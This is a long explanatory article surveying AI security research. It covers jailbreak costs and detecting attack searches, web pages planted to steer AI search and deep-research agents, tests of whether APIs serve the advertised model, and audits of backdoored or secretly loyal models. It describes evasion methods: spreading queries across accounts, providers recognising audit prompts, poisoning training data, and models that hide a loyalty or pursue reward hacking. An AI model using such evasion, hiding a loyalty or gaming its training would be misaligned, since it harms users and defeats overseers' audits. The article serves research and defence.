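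A new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. If as many as 1 percent of attempts still got through, independently of one another, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Its draft scale for jailbreak severity gives a lower ease-of-use score to a technique that needs many retries than to one that works on the first or second try.

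In July, the non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison that expresses the budget in dollars. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against four models under identical conditions, then estimated what an attacker with its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, a looser standard than Anthropic's requirement that it work on every question.

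An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost $58 to find, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. That figure is a lower bound for one kind of search, and it is not known whether the safeguards would fail at that price. The estimate also assumes an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, expert refinement increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

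### Recognising a search from its queries

Withholding scores, as OpenAI does on its strongest model, is not enough to remove the signal a search relies on. In separate work in October 2025, Zhang and colleagues successfully optimized against models that return only text.

Another approach is to look for the search itself, since trying small variations produces long runs of similar queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed this for image classifiers, where an attacker alters a picture slightly until the classifier mislabels it. Their detector works in four steps:

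1. Convert each image a customer sends into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar images get similar lists, and store the list in that account's history.
2. Find the 50 earlier queries in the history that are closest to the new one.
3. Raise an alarm if their average distance from it is below a threshold.
4. Clear the history and ban the account, either at once or after a random delay that hides which query raised the alarm.

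Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of ordinary images would raise an alarm. A service with a million queries a day would still get 1,000 false alarms, and they acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary.

Two kinds of search that used only the classifier's labels, not its scores, always succeeded. They took an average of 14,720 and 325,200 queries, but set off 288 and 6,377 alarms, respectively. That is one alarm for every 51 queries, almost the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. Searches that disguised their images with simple changes still set off at least 100 alarms each on average.

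The attacker loses an account with each alarm, so the strength of the defence depends on the price of accounts. At an illustrative 5 dollars each, 288 bans would add 1,440 dollars to the cost of one altered image.

The detector compares queries only within one account, so an attacker who spreads them over many accounts may never set it off. Spreading 14,720 queries at 50 per account takes about 295 accounts, roughly as many as the attacker would have lost to bans. The attacker therefore saves few accounts, but the provider gets no warning. Comparing queries across all accounts would close this gap but also produce more chance resemblances between strangers' queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that even harmless queries, such as successive stills from a security camera, can look like an attack.

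Honest customers of language models also send many similar queries. A company that runs GEPA, for example, sends thousands of requests with nearly the same instruction, so a provider can't distinguish it from an attacker by similarity alone. The provider can combine similarity with signs of harmful intent. In 2025, Anthropic suggested monitoring traffic for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a related rule to measure effort in its own test. It counted queries only from participants who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused.

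This kind of monitoring requires a record of past queries. City AM's *‘Safe’ version of Anthropic’s Mythos model hits market* reports that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to combat jailbreaks. Anthropic lists both offline monitoring and the classifiers among its safeguards for Fable 5, but doesn't say how many searches the monitoring catches.

A long record of past queries does little to help detect a search that sends few queries to the target. The most successful method in He and colleagues' comparison needed about four target calls per request, far too few for a detector that needs 50 similar queries. An attacker who searches on a model with public weights and sends only the finished prompt leaves no sequence of queries to detect, and Chen and colleagues state that their approach cannot detect such attacks.

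## Web pages written to change what AI search tells other people

An outsider can influence what a closed model tells other people without bypassing any safeguard. When someone asks an AI search tool or shopping assistant a question, the tool searches the web, adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, and has the model write an answer from that text, usually with links. Anyone who controls one of those pages therefore controls part of the model's input in other people's sessions.

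The owner of a page can also repeatedly revise it and query the assistant to find wording that changes the answers. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) assumes an attacker who can edit one page repeatedly and see the resulting ranking but nothing inside the model. Unlike an optimized prompt, a revised page can affect anyone whose question leads the assistant to retrieve it.

### The first experiments

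In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice generative engine optimization, after search engine optimization. They had a language model rewrite web pages in nine ways, such as adding quotations or simplifying the language. They then had GPT-3.5 answer each of 1,000 test questions using the top five Google results, with one of them rewritten. They measured a page's visibility by the share of the answer's words in sentences that cited the page, giving later sentences less weight.

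The chosen page had a visibility of 19.3 percent without rewriting, about the share one of five sources would get by chance. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2 percent, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2 percent. The abstract's "up to 40%" is a relative gain, equal to about 8 percentage points. Keyword stuffing, an old search-engine trick, lowered visibility to 17.7 percent. On Perplexity, a commercial service, adding quotations raised visibility from 24.1 to 29.1 percent.

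Much of the gain came from visibility that other pages lost. When the researchers added citations to all five pages at once, the fifth-ranked page's visibility more than doubled and the top page's fell by 30 percent.

Aggarwal and colleagues chose their rewrites in advance, but Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, searched for text that would promote a product. They gave Llama 2 a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended a machine priced at 199 dollars. The researchers then added a string of characters to that machine's entry, and after 100 rounds of optimization the machine became the top recommendation.

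They then compared 200 answers with and without the string. When they shuffled the catalogue, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40 percent of cases, but optimizing the string on shuffled catalogues made it much more reliable. The search used gradients, so an outsider could not have run it on a closed model. The string was also gibberish, which a shopper or a simple filter could notice.

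### Moving rankings on current assistants

A newer method, CORE, needs only the model's ranking. It adds text to a product's description, compares the product's rank with the desired one, and then has a language model revise the text. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports that review-style text put home and kitchen products in first place 78.5 to 83.5 percent of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

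Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested CORE on deployed assistants. They invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each. A brand's six products had the same specifications and nearly the same price. One page kept its original text, and the other five were each rewritten with a different rival method. They gave each assistant the six links and asked it to read the pages and rank the products.

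CORE's version came first for 61 of the 80 brands on ChatGPT (running GPT-6), 54 on Grok and 53 on Gemini 3.6. If the text made no difference, each version would come first for about 13. The researchers had tuned CORE's text on rankings from GPT-4o and ChatGPT, so the effect carried over to Grok and Gemini.

CORE's advantage did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which on average ranked CORE's version last and most often ranked the original first. Claude received the text through an API instead of opening the pages, but four other models tested the same way still favoured CORE's version.

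The order of the links also affected the ranking. CORE's version came first on ChatGPT for 73.8 percent of brands with the links in one order and 93.8 percent with the order reversed. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for ranking manipulation, therefore tests each list in ten random orders and takes the product's median rank.

These results probably overstate what a seller could achieve. Real products differ in price and quality, so wording would also have to outweigh those differences. The assistants were also given the links, so the test doesn't show that they would have found the pages themselves.

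### Getting a page into the answer

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI search tools would find planted material. They invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and posted about it on public platforms that the tools often cite. Eight of ten tools cited the posts within seven days, after delays ranging from 24 hours to more than five days. In the strongest case, 65.7 percent of later answers contained names, phrases or figures that the researchers had planted as markers.

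An invented concept is an easy case because no other page contradicts it. Southern (2026) notes in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that posts on other topics mostly failed to appear. Liu and colleagues do not claim that outsiders can reliably steer any answer they choose. In their matched tests, the choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. One article on a frequently cited platform had more effect than over 20 posts on rarely cited ones, and a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week even after 40 posts.

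The delay makes a long search against a live assistant impractical. If each revision took a day to reach the assistant, the 8,000 trials of Black-Box Tuning would take almost 22 years. A page's owner would have to test most drafts by giving them directly to a model, which may not rank them as the live assistant would. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek, which received the text directly, chose the same top product as ChatGPT for 66.3 percent of brands. Claude's rankings tended to run opposite to those of all three assistants.

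In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a report. They considered it unethical to post false material on the live web, so they intercepted the search results of three open-source agents. They changed the result for one page that the public can edit, such as a forum thread, by adding about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. They tested 176 questions on 11 topics.

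| Agent | Pages found per question | Altered result reached the agent | Report named the invention, all runs | Report named the invention, when the result reached the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 28.4 | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The abstract's figure of 38 to 51 percent matches the last column, which leaves out runs where the altered result never came up. Across all runs, the rate was 22 to 37 percent. In another test with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM named a non-existent compound in 10 percent of its reports.

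Commercial agents may differ widely in their exposure. On the same 176 questions, 12.1 percent of Gemini Deep Research's citations pointed to user-generated pages, compared with 0.4 percent of OpenAI Deep Research's. The researchers did not test how long an effect lasts, which depends on the altered page staying online and continuing to rank well in searches.

### Planted pages in practice

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters and cited a nonexistent championship. In his account, which the Namibian Sun reprinted, the Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and ChatGPT repeated the claim within 24 hours, but Claude did not. Some answers included a caveat that the page might be a joke, so Germain revised it. The OECD recorded the case in its AI incident monitor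 as *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026).

When Gizmodo checked later, Google answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT no longer credited Germain. The companies may have corrected the answers, or the answers may have changed because later searches found coverage of the hoax.

On May 15, Google amended its spam policies to say that they cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search. According to PPC Land (2026), this clarified existing rules and added no new ones. Google said it wanted to make clear that the policies cover all of Search, so there's no evidence that Germain's page prompted the change.

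Companies also sell this kind of influence. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes the trade, which Chinese media exposed in March. Some sellers had used fake reviews to get AI assistants to recommend a smart wristband that didn't exist, and others had presented invented experts as hospital doctors. Some agencies question the assistants before and after a campaign and treat the client's appearance in the answer as proof that they delivered.

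Liu and colleagues paid a vendor 14 dollars for a campaign to change AI search answers. The vendor published 13 posts about an invented research topic on five platforms within 28 minutes, and one AI search tool cited a post within an hour. A single purchase can't show how often such campaigns work.

### Editing and deception

Honest editing can also change an answer. In the experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, making a page more fluent raised its visibility from 19.3 to 24.7 percent, almost as much as adding statistics did. A seller who writes more clearly or adds a missing measurement gives both the assistant and the customer better information.

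Aggarwal and colleagues call all their methods non-adversarial, in contrast to Kumar and Lakkaraju's optimized strings. But a language model that has to add statistics to a page that has none may invent them. Kong and colleagues checked 400 rewritten product descriptions for numbers that contradicted the specifications or were not supported by them. Their checker flagged 86 descriptions, including all 80 produced by the statistics method.

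Only 6 of the other 320 descriptions failed the check, but it covered just numbers. Each method also rewrote seven customer reviews per product, and a real shop that did this would be attributing to its customers words they never wrote.

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) proposes a different standard, under which optimization is cooperative if it makes a page more visible while keeping the assistant's answers useful. Unlike a ranking, this standard includes the effect on the person asking.

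Google defines spam as techniques used to "deceive users or manipulate our Search systems", so a page could break the rules even if every statement on it were true. The definition includes no threshold for when adapting a site's writing to an assistant becomes manipulation.

### Defences in retrieval

A common filter measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it works against gibberish. In the CORE experiments on Gemini 2.5, average perplexity was 31 for ordinary descriptions, 33 for review-style text and 1,488 for optimized strings. A threshold that caught the strings would therefore miss the reviews.

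Zhang and colleagues tested three filters of this kind on forum text. The filters had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The altered text was also more fluent than the genuine posts, so a filter that removed unusual writing would mostly remove genuine posts.

Checking the finished reports did no better. Reports that named the invention had a similarity of 0.86 to 0.89 to clean reports on the same question, while clean reports on different questions about the same topic had a similarity of 0.72 to 0.80 to each other. The second range is a weak baseline because different questions should produce different reports. Comparing repeated clean runs of the same question would have been fairer, though a provider would not normally know which report was clean.

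Blocking sources was more effective. Zhang and colleagues removed eight user-generated sites from Co-STORM's results, which stops any attack through those sites. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and a grading model's score for the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that such scores don't capture the value of first-hand experience, which is often what people want from a forum. The block also doesn't stop attacks through other sites that the public can edit.

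STORM found the most pages and still named the invention most often, partly because a wider search is more likely to include the altered page. OmniThink, which passes on only the passages most relevant to each part of its report, was the most resistant. The agents differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of searching more widely or of filtering passages.

Agents given whole forum threads instead of short search excerpts named the invention somewhat less often, even though the planted text was ten times as long. With three altered pages, the share of exposed runs that named it fell from 62 to 53 percent for Co-STORM, from 52 to 41 percent for STORM and from 42 to 30 percent for OmniThink.

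Another defence, called provenance tagging, records where each claim came from so that the agent can give less weight to a claim with a single source. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) tests this defence in an offline environment with invented brands. The attack plants a buying guide that agrees with mainstream advice but adds an invented measure of quality, which the agent may then research. The guide never mentions the product the attacker wants to promote, so checking it for advertising would reveal nothing. A harder version of the attack places the measure on two sites, so it no longer has a single source. The 14-dollar campaign, which put posts on five platforms, suggests that a second site costs an attacker very little.

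## Testing whether an API serves the model it names

A customer who pays for a named model sees only the answers. The provider may have compressed the model to save computing power, updated it, or sent the request to a cheaper model without changing the bill. The risk is greater with resellers, which pass requests on to models that other companies run.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (each is one model as offered by one company) from three of the resellers, using a fingerprinting program that matches answers to known models. Eleven endpoints failed. Two sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But four of the 11 most resembled a larger or newer model from the same family as the one named, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. Endpoints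 that passed could still perform poorly. The program identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, yet the model answered about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84 percent through Google's own API.

A model's answers can also get worse by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

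### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the customer's question as a standard statistical one: do two sets of answers come from the same distribution? Their study is now history, since it covered Llama models as companies sold them in the summer of 2024 and newer tests cost far less. Many of those tests still follow the same plan:

1. Send the same prompts, several times each, to the API and to a trusted copy of the model.
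2. Measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers had the same token.
3. Calculate the distance, which is the average similarity within the first set, plus that within the second, minus twice the similarity between them.
4. Shuffle all the answers into two random sets many times and calculate the distance each time. (Drawing fresh pairs of sets from the trusted copy also works.)
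5. Conclude that the models differ if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The trusted copy answers blue, blue, blue, green, and the API answers blue, green, green, green. Half of the pairs within each set match, and 6 of the 16 pairs between the sets do, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. There are 70 ways to split the eight answers into two sets of four, and 34 of them give a distance at least that large, so the difference could easily be chance. With 40 answers from each side in the same proportions, fewer than one random split in 10,000 would give a distance as large as the one between the actual sets.

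In simulations, Gao and colleagues tested for altered models using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt. The alterations were watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights in a less precise number format. The test's median power, meaning the share of altered models it detected, was 77.4 percent. It detected every complete swap of one model for another, except between some Llama models, where its power fell to about 75 percent.

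They then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test can't show why an endpoint differs. A compressed copy, a watermark or a wrongly implemented sampling setting could all produce the same result.

### A provider that mixes models

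Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the available tests against a provider that wants to avoid detection. Asking the model its name is unreliable, because the provider can add a hidden instruction telling the model to call itself Llama. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style were about 50 percent accurate at telling compressed models from the originals, the same as guessing. Benchmarks were little better, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its compressed version scored 77.8.

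Model Equality Testing had less than 20 percent power against compressed versions of smaller models. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power, but their median also covered watermarks and coarser compression. When the provider sent only a fifth of requests to a compressed version of a larger model, power fell to about 5 percent, no better than the false-alarm rate.

A substitute model is harder to detect when the API sends it only some of the requests. Suppose the genuine model answers "seven" to some question 30 percent of the time and the substitute does so 70 percent of the time. Sending every request to the substitute raises the share of "seven" answers by 40 points, but sending it 10 percent of requests raises the share by only 4, to 34 percent. With 50 answers, chance alone typically moves the share by about 6 points. Detecting a shift one-tenth as large takes roughly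 100 times as many answers.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, avoids some of this dilution by examining answers one at a time. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings, such as temperature, tend to shift all the answers together, so the auditor corrects for a common shift before counting the answers that still stand out. With 200 answers, the method detected a 10 percent mix at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Model Equality Testing detected none in the settings where the two methods were compared. But *API-TAIL* also detected practically none in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use the method on a closed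 model.

### Tracking log-probabilities

If the API returns log-probabilities, requesting a single token can be enough to detect a change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x", asked for one token and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. They did this ten times for each of the two versions they were comparing and averaged each token's values. If one token's average moves from −0.40 to −0.45 and another's from −1.30 to −1.20, the distance between the versions is the average size of the two changes, 0.075. Servers return slightly different values even when nothing has changed, so the test involves shuffling the responses between the two versions to check whether the distance exceeds this usual fluctuation.

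The prompt doesn't have to relate to the change, because most modifications alter weights throughout the model. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. On controlled changes to five open models, it had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing.

They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two companies declined to share details and two did not reply.

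The method works only where providers return scores, and GPT-6 Astra returns none. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 23 percent of the endpoints that responded returned scores.

### Searching for sensitive prompts

The 2026 work by Chauvin and colleagues comes close to this sensitivity using only text, by searching for prompts where the model's top tokens are about equally likely. Suppose two tokens tie for first place with a logit of 5.00, so each appears half the time, and a small update raises one of them to 5.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises only to 50.25 percent. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, which almost never appears. If the logits had started at 5 and 3, the answer at this low temperature would have been the same before and after the update.

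The researchers found such prompts by sending random short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those whose answers differed. Rounding and small variations on the servers make exact ties common, though they should otherwise be extremely rare. The search took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the APIs they tried. They collected 50 reference answers for each of five prompts, and each later check used three answers per prompt.

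Over 23 days, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints this way and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which requests for a Mistral model were redirected to an entirely different model. The method is poorly suited to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 because customers cannot lower the temperature on those models. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first token.

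In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) search for questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. They have the genuine model propose obscure numerical facts, ask it about each one again under varied settings, and keep the questions it answers consistently, even if the answer is wrong. In a test with four models, the genuine model repeated 84 to 93 percent of its stored answers, and other models matched 44 to 79 percent of them.

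This approach caught all 155 substitutions by cheaper or similarly priced models and raised no false alarms in 16 honest trials. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 reseller endpoints. Auditing GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents, so outsiders can still test a leading model that offers neither log-probabilities nor temperature control.

A third search chooses prompts by how many queries they will need. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, which uses prompts that request random numbers or strings, because models differ in which "random" answers they give most often. The auditor first runs a small pilot on the genuine model and likely substitutes, estimates how many queries each prompt would need, and picks the prompt with the lowest estimate before sending anything to the suspect API. When 30 percent of responses came from a substitute, IRIS detected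 it 85 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent. These figures cover only pairs of models that were distinguishable enough to qualify.

### The cost of a check

Some text-only tests need few queries even without a search. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. They send five fixed prompts to the API 50 times each and compare the answers with 5,000 stored answers from the genuine model. For the four models they examined most closely, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test was right more than 99.5 percent of the time.

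The table gives the cost of querying the tested API once the auditor has a reference. The first three figures are calculated from the published token counts or yearly costs at GPT-4.1's prices, while the others use the prices of the models tested.

| Test | What the auditor reads | Requests per check | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing, Gao and colleagues | Answers of up to 50 tokens | 250 | About 16 cents |
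| Log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues | Scores for one token | 10 | About 0.02 cents |
| Undecided prompts, Chauvin and colleagues | One token | 15 | About 0.03 cents |
| Choices from a list, Miao and colleagues | A short answer | 250 | 0.3 to 4.8 cents |
| Edge-of-knowledge questions, Fang and colleagues | Numerical answers | Varies | About 67 cents for GPT-6 Astra |

The published yearly costs make the gap between text and log-probabilities look larger than it is. Model Equality Testing costs $146, undecided prompts cost $2.20 and log-probability tracking costs 14 cents. But the $2.20 pays for a complete check every hour, while the 14 cents pays for only one request an hour, so the ten requests needed for a check take ten hours. Per check, undecided prompts cost only about one and a half times as much as log-probability tracking.

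### The need for a trusted reference

Each of these tests compares an API's outputs with a reference. For an open model, the auditor can run the published weights. For a reseller, the auditor can use the original provider's API. A customer who buys a closed model directly from its provider has neither, and can only compare the API's current outputs with outputs saved earlier. This can reveal a change since then, but not whether the provider was serving the advertised model to begin with.

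Even with a good reference, a difference may come from the settings rather than the model. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but added instructions, such as to answer in lower case or in a set format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1 percent of its audits. A reseller may therefore fail this test only because it added an instruction of its own. The questions Fang and colleagues use are less sensitive to such changes and produced no false alarms in 30 honest trials under six configurations.

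### When the provider recognises the test

A provider could pass any of these tests by sending recognised audit prompts to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues suggest that it could recognise them by matching incoming prompts against known benchmarks. Other audit prompts are easy to spot, such as a lone "x" sent every hour or a request for a random colour sent 50 times. Using the genuine model for audits would cost very little, since an audit of 250 requests is only 0.025 percent of a million requests.

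In their 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could store log-probabilities for short prompts and replay them, but argue that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Fang and colleagues use test questions that look ordinary, so they are harder to recognise, and that the auditor can easily replace. They don't claim that this is secure against a provider that recognises the questions perfectly. *API-TAIL* sends each prompt only once and draws many of its prompts from real conversations, so there is less of a pattern to spot.

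A provider can also cheat without recognising the test. The IRIS paper cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprinting audits.

### Attested hardware

Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments the most robust answer to these forms of cheating. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software and weights are running there. The attestation identifies the weights by a hash, a short string that would change if any weight changed. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the model. Because this verifies what the machine is running rather than a sample of its answers, the provider gains nothing by recognising an audit prompt, provided that customers can confirm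 their own requests reach that machine.

The slowdown was modest in their test, which ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3 percent. With a single request, it fell by 15 percent. The largest commercial models run on many chips at once, which this test did not cover.

The main obstacle is that providers have to adopt the system. They would need to use suitable hardware, publish hashes and let outsiders inspect their serving software, and customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. With a closed model, the provider also decides which hash to publish under the model's name, so a matching hash doesn't show that the model is as good as advertised. But if an outside evaluator recorded the hash of the version it tested, customers could check that they were getting the same one.

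## Two experiments on what auditors can find from outputs alone

Tests of model identity compare an API's answers with those of a trusted copy. An auditor who suspects a hidden tendency usually has nothing to compare with and may not know what the tendency is. Two studies from 2026 measured how much such an auditor can learn from outputs. In one, researchers trained a political loyalty into language models, then tried to uncover it by questioning the models. In the other, researchers varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing capacity together in three kinds of audit.

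### Models loyal to one politician

A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of a particular person or organization, its principal, while appearing to work normally. This extends the idea of a backdoor, in which a fixed trigger, such as a code phrase, sets off a fixed behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that an adversary could plant either in a model that a government uses, mainly by poisoning its training data. They cite a security researcher who in 2025 placed text in public code repositories that became part of DeepSeek R1's training data, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. They think current models are not yet capable of the most sophisticated loyalties, in which the model would scheme for its principal in any situation, without a trigger.

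Lamerton and Roger built a simpler version in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users to take extreme and harmful action in favour of one unnamed politician. The models do this only when the user holds extreme views that would benefit that politician if the user acted on them, and they behave like ordinary assistants with everyone else.

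The training set had about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some, the model encouraged an extreme supporter of the politician. In others, the user supported the same politician without extreme intent, or had extreme intent but supported someone else, and the model refused. On new conversations where the user both supported the politician and had extreme intent, all three models showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5 percent of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1 percent of those about another politician.

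The refusals in the training data account for much of this precision. A fourth model, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained without these refusals, showed the behaviour in 22 percent of the first kind of conversation and 19 percent of the second. The precision also took a lot of training, whereas an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger sentence worked every time after fewer than 900 examples.

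### Five fixed techniques

Lamerton and Roger gave auditors four levels of information, plus a "ceiling" at which the auditor knows everything and only has to confirm it. At each level they applied five fixed techniques:

1. Ask the model directly about its loyalty.
2. Write the beginning of an admission and have the model continue it.
3. Do the same in a supposedly private scratchpad where the model plans its answer.
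4. Remove the chat format and have the model continue a piece of raw text.
5. Start a conversation and let the model write both the user's turns and its own.

Each technique used ten hand-written prompts. The researchers sampled three answers to each prompt, which gave 30 answers per technique, model and level. An answer counted as a detection if it revealed or displayed the specific loyalty. Vague claims of secret goals did not count, because models often invent such goals under this kind of pressure. The table combines the results for the three main models.

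| Level | What the auditor knows | Detections in 450 completions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 |
| 3 | The same, and what activates this loyalty | 0 |
| 4 | The same as level 2, and who the politician is | 21 (4.7%) |
| Ceiling | Both the politician and what activates the loyalty | 52 (11.6%) |

Thirty completions is a small sample. A technique that worked 10 percent of the time would still fail all 30 times about 4 percent of the time. But the techniques found nothing at levels 1 to 3 in 3,150 completions from the seven models that Lamerton and Roger trained, so a success rate of even 1 percent across all the techniques, levels and models is very unlikely.

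At level 3, the auditors knew which kind of user would trigger the behaviour but still found nothing. Most of the fixed techniques ask the model to describe itself, and asking about extreme users doesn't put the model in a conversation with one. To create that conversation, the auditor also has to know whom the user should support.

Once the auditors could name the politician, direct questions worked best, exposing the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of answers, depending on the model. The scratchpad technique still revealed nothing. Three untrained Qwen models never gave a qualifying answer to the same prompts, even at the ceiling, so leading questions alone don't explain the improvement.

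For three of the seven models, the researchers mixed the loyalty data with ordinary conversations, so that it made up only 3 to 12.5 percent of the training set. These models still showed the loyalty in 56 to 65 percent of suitable conversations. At level 4, the fixed techniques caught them only twice in 450 completions.

An outsider with an ordinary chat interface could use only the first technique as described. The others require the auditor either to write part of the model's answer, which Claude Fable 5.1 does not allow, or to prompt the model without the chat format.

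### Petri, an automated auditor

Unlike a fixed set of prompts, an automated auditor can follow up on a suspicious answer. Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool from October 2025, starts from a seed instruction, a short description of what to look for. An auditing model uses this instruction to hold conversations with the target, playing the part of users and tools. A judge model then scores the transcripts for signs of unwanted behaviour.

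Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits per model at each level. The loyalty never activated at levels 1 to 3, and the trained models scored close to untrained ones at levels 1 to 4. Petri regularly set off the behaviour only at the ceiling. Reading those transcripts themselves, the researchers found it in 40 percent of audits of the smallest model and the 32B model, and in 50 percent of audits of the 7B model.

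At the ceiling, however, Petri also produced false signals. The untrained 1.5B model gave answers that looked loyal in 70 percent of its audits, compared with 40 percent for the model that really had the loyalty, so an auditor who looked only at these transcripts would have suspected the wrong model. The seed instruction told Petri to play angry supporters of the politician, and an untrained model may go along with such a user without favouring anyone.

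A better test is to change only the politician's name. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7B model, the fixed techniques gave a detection rate of 18 percent for the real principal and 4 to 8 percent for four others. Petri's scores separated the real principal from the others on three of its four measures. Outsiders could make this comparison on a closed service because it doesn't need an untrained copy of the model, but they would first need to suspect the right person.

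Petri may also have missed the loyalty because its conversations seemed artificial. The activation conditions included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's test. Models can often tell when someone is testing them, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. According to Anthropic, an add-on to the third version can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Outsiders may not have a closed product's hidden instructions, which would limit how realistic their own tests could be.

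### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a known problem and other groups try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that secretly pursued reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how its training was scored. Three of the four teams found the objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to API access did not.

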